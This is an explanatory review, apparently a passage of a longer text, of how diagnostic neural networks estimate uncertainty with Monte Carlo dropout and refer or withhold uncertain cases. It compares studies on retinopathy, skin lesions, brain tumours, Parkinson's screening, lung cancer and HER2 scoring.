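| One peak near 0 or 1 | Plausible models agree on a diagnosis | Use the prediction, if the input is familiar |
| Narrow peak near 0.5 | The patient's data fit both diagnoses | Do a different kind of test or ask a person |
| Flat spread or two peaks | The program has seen too few similar patients | Refuse to predict, and collect data on similar patients |

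*Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviews 30 studies and gives similar advice. It suggests reducing epistemic uncertainty with more training data or input features. The aleatoric uncertainty that remains can help patients and doctors decide whether a prediction is reliable enough to use. However, the most common method in these studies was Monte Carlo dropout scored by the variance of the draws, which does not show how many peaks a distribution has.

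### Referring retinal photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Nandy and colleagues later studied with Dirichlet networks. The training images came from a public Kaggle collection, and doctors had graded them from 0 (no disease) to 4. One network detected mild or worse disease (grades 1 to 4), and another detected moderate or worse disease (grades 2 to 4). For each image, each network used Monte Carlo dropout to produce 100 estimates of the probability that the eye was diseased.

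For one image, every draw was 1.0. For another, the draws had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly classified the eye as healthy. For a third, the draws had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly classified the eye as diseased.

The mean and standard deviation of a predictive distribution do not determine its shape. A mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27 can come from a Beta distribution with a single peak at 1, or from two separate clusters with 68% of the draws at 0.87 and 32% at 0.29.

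Leibig and colleagues ranked the test images by standard deviation and referred the most uncertain ones. In detecting mild or worse disease, referring 20% of the images raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. The table gives the AUROC for the remaining images. AUROC here is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher probability of disease than a healthy one. Messidor is a separate collection of images that the networks had not trained on.

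| Test images and task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The entropy of a single prediction, made with dropout off, was much worse than the standard deviation for choosing which images to refer. For mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of images did worse than referring images at random. But the entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well as the standard deviation. Referral therefore benefited from averaging many draws but did not depend on the shape of their distribution.

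Many of the most uncertain images were close to the boundary between healthy and diseased. Grades 0 and 1 dominated this group when the boundary lay between them, and grades 1 and 2 dominated when the boundary was moved up a grade. Uncertain images also came more often from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye. With a threshold of 0.2 on the standard deviation, such patients accounted for nearly 20% of referred images and about 8% of the others.

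These cases resemble class overlap, although the score measured disagreement. One reason may be that predictions tend to spread most when their average is near 0.5, as Grefsrud and colleagues found in their tests.

Leibig and colleagues tested the networks on unfamiliar images using 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet. Average uncertainty was higher for the photographs than for retinal images, especially in the network that detected moderate disease. But the networks were also uncertain about many Kaggle retinal images, so the photographs were hard to pick out. Messidor images had lower average uncertainty than Kaggle test images, even though Messidor was the unfamiliar source. The networks also classified Messidor images more accurately, so the low uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy but not to the images' source.

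Leibig and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to unfamiliar images depends on the task. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder to reproduce the network's features for the Kaggle training images. Its errors were clearly larger for everyday photographs and slightly larger for Messidor images. Weiss and colleagues also found that a feature-based score detected unfamiliar images better than disagreement did.

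### What a specialist adds

Referral helps only if the specialist does better than the program on the referred cases. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) estimated this benefit for a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They averaged the predictions from ten dropout draws for each image and used the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score. Accuracy was 83.6% without referral, 90% after referring the most uncertain 25% of images and 95% after referring 40%.

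They then estimated the combined accuracy of the network and a dermatologist. Referring 35% of the images to a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time gave an accuracy of almost 90%. With a beginner who is right 60% of the time, it was better not to refer any images.

These estimates assume that dermatologists are as accurate on referred images as on ordinary ones, and Mobiny and colleagues acknowledge that referred images may be harder. Based on the reported figures, the network would be right on a little over 60% of the referred images. If dermatologists' accuracy on them also fell to that level, referral would not improve overall accuracy.

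The benefit also varied by disease. For melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and dermatofibroma (a harmless growth), uncertainty was not reliably higher when the network was wrong, so referral did not improve accuracy on the remaining images. Lack of data might explain the result for dermatofibroma, which had only 115 images in the dataset, but melanoma had 1,113.

Average uncertainty was generally higher for lesion types with fewer training images, which fits the usual account of epistemic uncertainty. Vascular lesions were an exception. They had only 142 images, but they look different from the other types, and the network's uncertainty about them was low.

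Mobiny and colleagues also plotted predictive distributions for 12 individual images, three of which the model misclassified with confidence. The plots are smooth curves, but each appears to be based on only ten draws, which is too few to count peaks reliably.

### Refusing to diagnose a brain tumour

Prince, Ghosh and colleagues used far more draws in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI* (2023). Adamantinomatous craniopharyngioma is a tumour near the pituitary gland. Specialists can identify it from MRI scans with 86% accuracy, but 91% of diagnoses still require a biopsy. The researchers trained a network on scans from 53 patients to distinguish this tumour from others in the same area, then tested it on 33 patients.

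Only the last layer had uncertain weights. They obtained its draws in three steps:

1. They trained the network twice, from different random starts, and averaged the weights visited during training to get two good settings.
2. They found the few directions in which the weights had varied most and joined the two settings with a curve in this smaller space. They adjusted the middle of the curve so that settings along it also classified the training images well. Dold and colleagues used a similar path between language-model adapters.
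3. They drew 5,000 settings with elliptical slice sampling, a form of Markov chain sampling for Gaussian priors. Each step draws a random setting from the prior and looks for the next setting on an ellipse through that draw and the current setting. It accepts a point if the point fits the data better than a randomly chosen threshold, and otherwise tries points closer to the current setting.

For all but one patient, the average probabilities of the two diagnoses hardly differed. The researchers tried withholding a diagnosis when the difference was not statistically significant, which left fewer patients with a diagnosis but did not improve accuracy. With 5,000 draws, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the significance test was a poor way to find averages near 0.5.

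The spread was more informative and was usually wider for patients with craniopharyngioma. The researchers therefore used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each patient's distribution with those of the two diagnostic groups. This test measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves and gives a p-value, which is small when a gap that large would be unlikely if both samples came from the same distribution. The method assigns the patient to the group with the higher p-value.

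Finally, they combined this comparison with the ordinary prediction, which chooses the diagnosis with the higher average probability. If the two methods gave different diagnoses, the program returned none.

| Method | Accuracy | Craniopharyngiomas missed | Other tumours misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average probability | 68.6% | 11.8% | 50.0% |
| Comparison of distributions | 85.7% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
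| Both methods agree | 95.5% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

The program refused to diagnose 12 patients, ten of whom had other tumours. The reported figures are not fully consistent. The percentages imply 35 cases, not 33, and the last row's error rates imply one mistake among 15 craniopharyngiomas and one among eight other tumours, which would make the accuracy 91.3%, not 95.5%. The abstract gives a starting accuracy of 80.8%, but the results give 68.6%.

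More seriously, the comparison groups appear to consist of the test patients themselves, grouped by their known diagnoses. If so, the comparison used information that would not be available for a new patient, and the reported accuracy is probably higher than it would be for new patients.

Unusually, Prince and colleagues also interpreted a wide spread as evidence for one of the diagnoses. Under the rule in the first table, it would be a reason to refuse. The study had so few patients that the difference in spread between the two groups may not recur elsewhere.

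### Parkinson's screening by webcam

In *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings*, Islam, Adnan and colleagues (2026) tested referral on a larger scale. Their program, PARK, analyses webcam recordings of people smiling, tapping their fingers and reading a sentence aloud. It uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the probability of Parkinson's disease and the uncertainty of that estimate. Its accuracy was about 80% over 320 test sessions.

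The researchers divided the sessions into four groups by uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the draws. Accuracy was 87.4% in the group with the lowest uncertainty (below 0.015) and 66.7% in the group with the highest (above 0.045).

Spread was therefore a useful guide to accuracy, but the most uncertain group had only 21 sessions. Those sessions accounted for seven of the program's 63 errors, so refusing to predict for them would raise overall accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.3%.

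A prediction in this study can also be placed in the most uncertain group when its draws do not strongly contradict each other. Beta(51, 51), which represents 50 cases of each class, has a narrow peak, but its standard deviation of 0.049 is enough to put it in that group. Predictions in the middle of the range tended to have more spread. Among those between 0.3 and 0.4, none were in the least uncertain group and 58% were in the two most uncertain groups. Some of the highly uncertain predictions may therefore reflect overlap between people with and without the disease.

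PARK withholds a result when the 95% interval of its predictions includes both diagnoses. It therefore withholds results for distributions centred on 0.5, whether they have one peak or two. However, it can miss overlap between the diagnoses when the distribution is centred slightly to one side of 0.5. If the interval covers about two standard deviations on either side of the mean, a mean prediction of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would count as a clear negative, although the odds are nearly even.

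Islam and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases for clinician review, a repeat assessment or more data collection, but they do not say which cases need which response. In their review of errors, 20 of the 38 false positives included at least one poor-quality video, and in 22 the participant had not followed the instructions properly. Repeating the recording might correct some of these errors. Of the 25 false negatives, 19 had no visible symptoms in at least one task, and 6 had none in any of the three. Better recordings would probably not help people with no visible symptoms, who may need a different test.

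### Equal spread for right and wrong answers

In another 2026 study, the spread of predictions did not help identify errors. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026) trained a network to classify microscope images of lung tissue as benign, adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. They made 20 dropout predictions for each of 2,250 test images and measured spread as the standard deviation across those predictions, averaged over the three classes.

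The average spread was slightly smaller for the 114 errors (0.0261) than for the 2,136 correct predictions (0.0269), although the researchers had expected it to be larger when the network was wrong. The two distributions overlapped almost completely, so referring the most uncertain images would not have removed a higher proportion of errors than of correct predictions. In the text, the researchers withdraw an earlier claim that uncertainty separated the errors, but a figure caption still includes it.

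Sunitha and Vellingiri give two reasons. First, dropout changed the network's predictions very little. Second, three parts of the training discouraged confident predictions. The loss gave less weight to easy images, no label gave a class a probability of 1, and some training images were mixtures of two others. These methods moved the probabilities for easy and hard images towards the middle, which reduced the difference in spread between the two groups.

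The slope of the sigmoid function is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. The same variation in the logit therefore normally produces about 25 times as much spread in the predicted probability on a borderline case as on a confident one. The reported calibration error implies that this network's average confidence was only about 0.7, although it was right about 94% of the time. At 0.7, the slope is 0.21, almost the same as at 0.5, so most of the usual difference in spread between borderline and confident cases disappears.

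Another possible explanation is that the classes overlap. In 133 of the 134 errors in its final predictions, the network confused the two cancers, which pathologists also find difficult to tell apart. If every draw gives both cancers similar probabilities, a small spread is correct, and spread alone is not enough to find errors.

Sunitha and Vellingiri suggest replacing the standard deviation with entropy or mutual information. Entropy seems more promising, because mutual information, like the standard deviation, measures disagreement and could miss the same errors. They also suggest stronger dropout or a small deep ensemble, which might help if the draws were too similar.

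### Does the shape show what to do?

None of these studies used the number of peaks to make a decision.

| Study | Condition | What the decision used |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Diabetic retinopathy | Spread |
| Mobiny and colleagues | Skin lesions | Entropy of the averaged prediction |
| Prince and colleagues | Brain tumours | Average and a comparison of whole distributions |
| Islam and colleagues | Parkinson's disease | Whether the interval included both diagnoses |
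| Sunitha and Vellingiri | Lung cancer | Spread, tested but not recommended |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used by Prince and colleagues comes closest to using the distribution's shape, because it is sensitive to more than spread. They also had enough draws to count separate peaks, but did not do so. The studies support referring uncertain patients in some settings, but do not directly test whether a distribution with two peaks should be handled differently from one with a single peak.

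Judging a prediction by its spread alone can give the wrong response when the distribution has a narrow peak near 0.5. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* (2026) describes a program that scores breast cancer samples for HER2, a protein that helps determine treatment. The program makes 256 dropout predictions and divides its ordinary confidence by their standard deviation. If this ratio is below a threshold, which ranges from 11.6 to 21.2 depending on the predicted score, the program gives no score. A prediction with a confidence of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a ratio of 25, so the program would score the sample despite the even odds.

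Separating the two kinds of uncertainty could avoid this problem. Keerthana and Hussain (2026) did so in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, for a network that sorts patient records into five categories of genetic disease. The error rate was 12% in the most uncertain third of the test records and 6% in the least uncertain third. However, the network made only ten errors on 150 records, and these figures imply that just one was in the middle third, so the error rate did not rise consistently with uncertainty. Keerthana and Hussain also could not confirm that the data came from real patients.

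When the predictive distribution has a narrow peak near 0.5, doing a different test seems better than asking someone to look at the same data. Islam and colleagues asked three specialists to assess recordings of 30 participants without access to their medical histories. The specialists' accuracies were 76.5%, 80.2% and 86.9%, while PARK's was 83.7%. Examining a patient in person gives a specialist more information than the recordings do. Similarly, a biopsy can distinguish brain tumours that look alike on an MRI scan.

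When the predictive distribution has two peaks, collecting more labelled cases may improve later predictions but does not help the current patient. With either two peaks or a narrow peak, the program should not decide alone, so the immediate response is much the same. The difference matters more to the developers, because the model would learn much more from a patient's biopsy result when the distribution has two peaks than when it has a narrow peak.

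A single peak near 0 or 1 is not enough reason to accept a prediction. Mobiny and colleagues' network made confident errors, and Leibig and colleagues' networks were less uncertain about retinas from a new collection than about familiar ones. A clinic would need a separate check for unfamiliar images, such as Leibig and colleagues' autoencoder, before using the distribution's shape to choose a response. That check would still miss a mistake on a familiar-looking melanoma if all the draws agreed on the wrong diagnosis.
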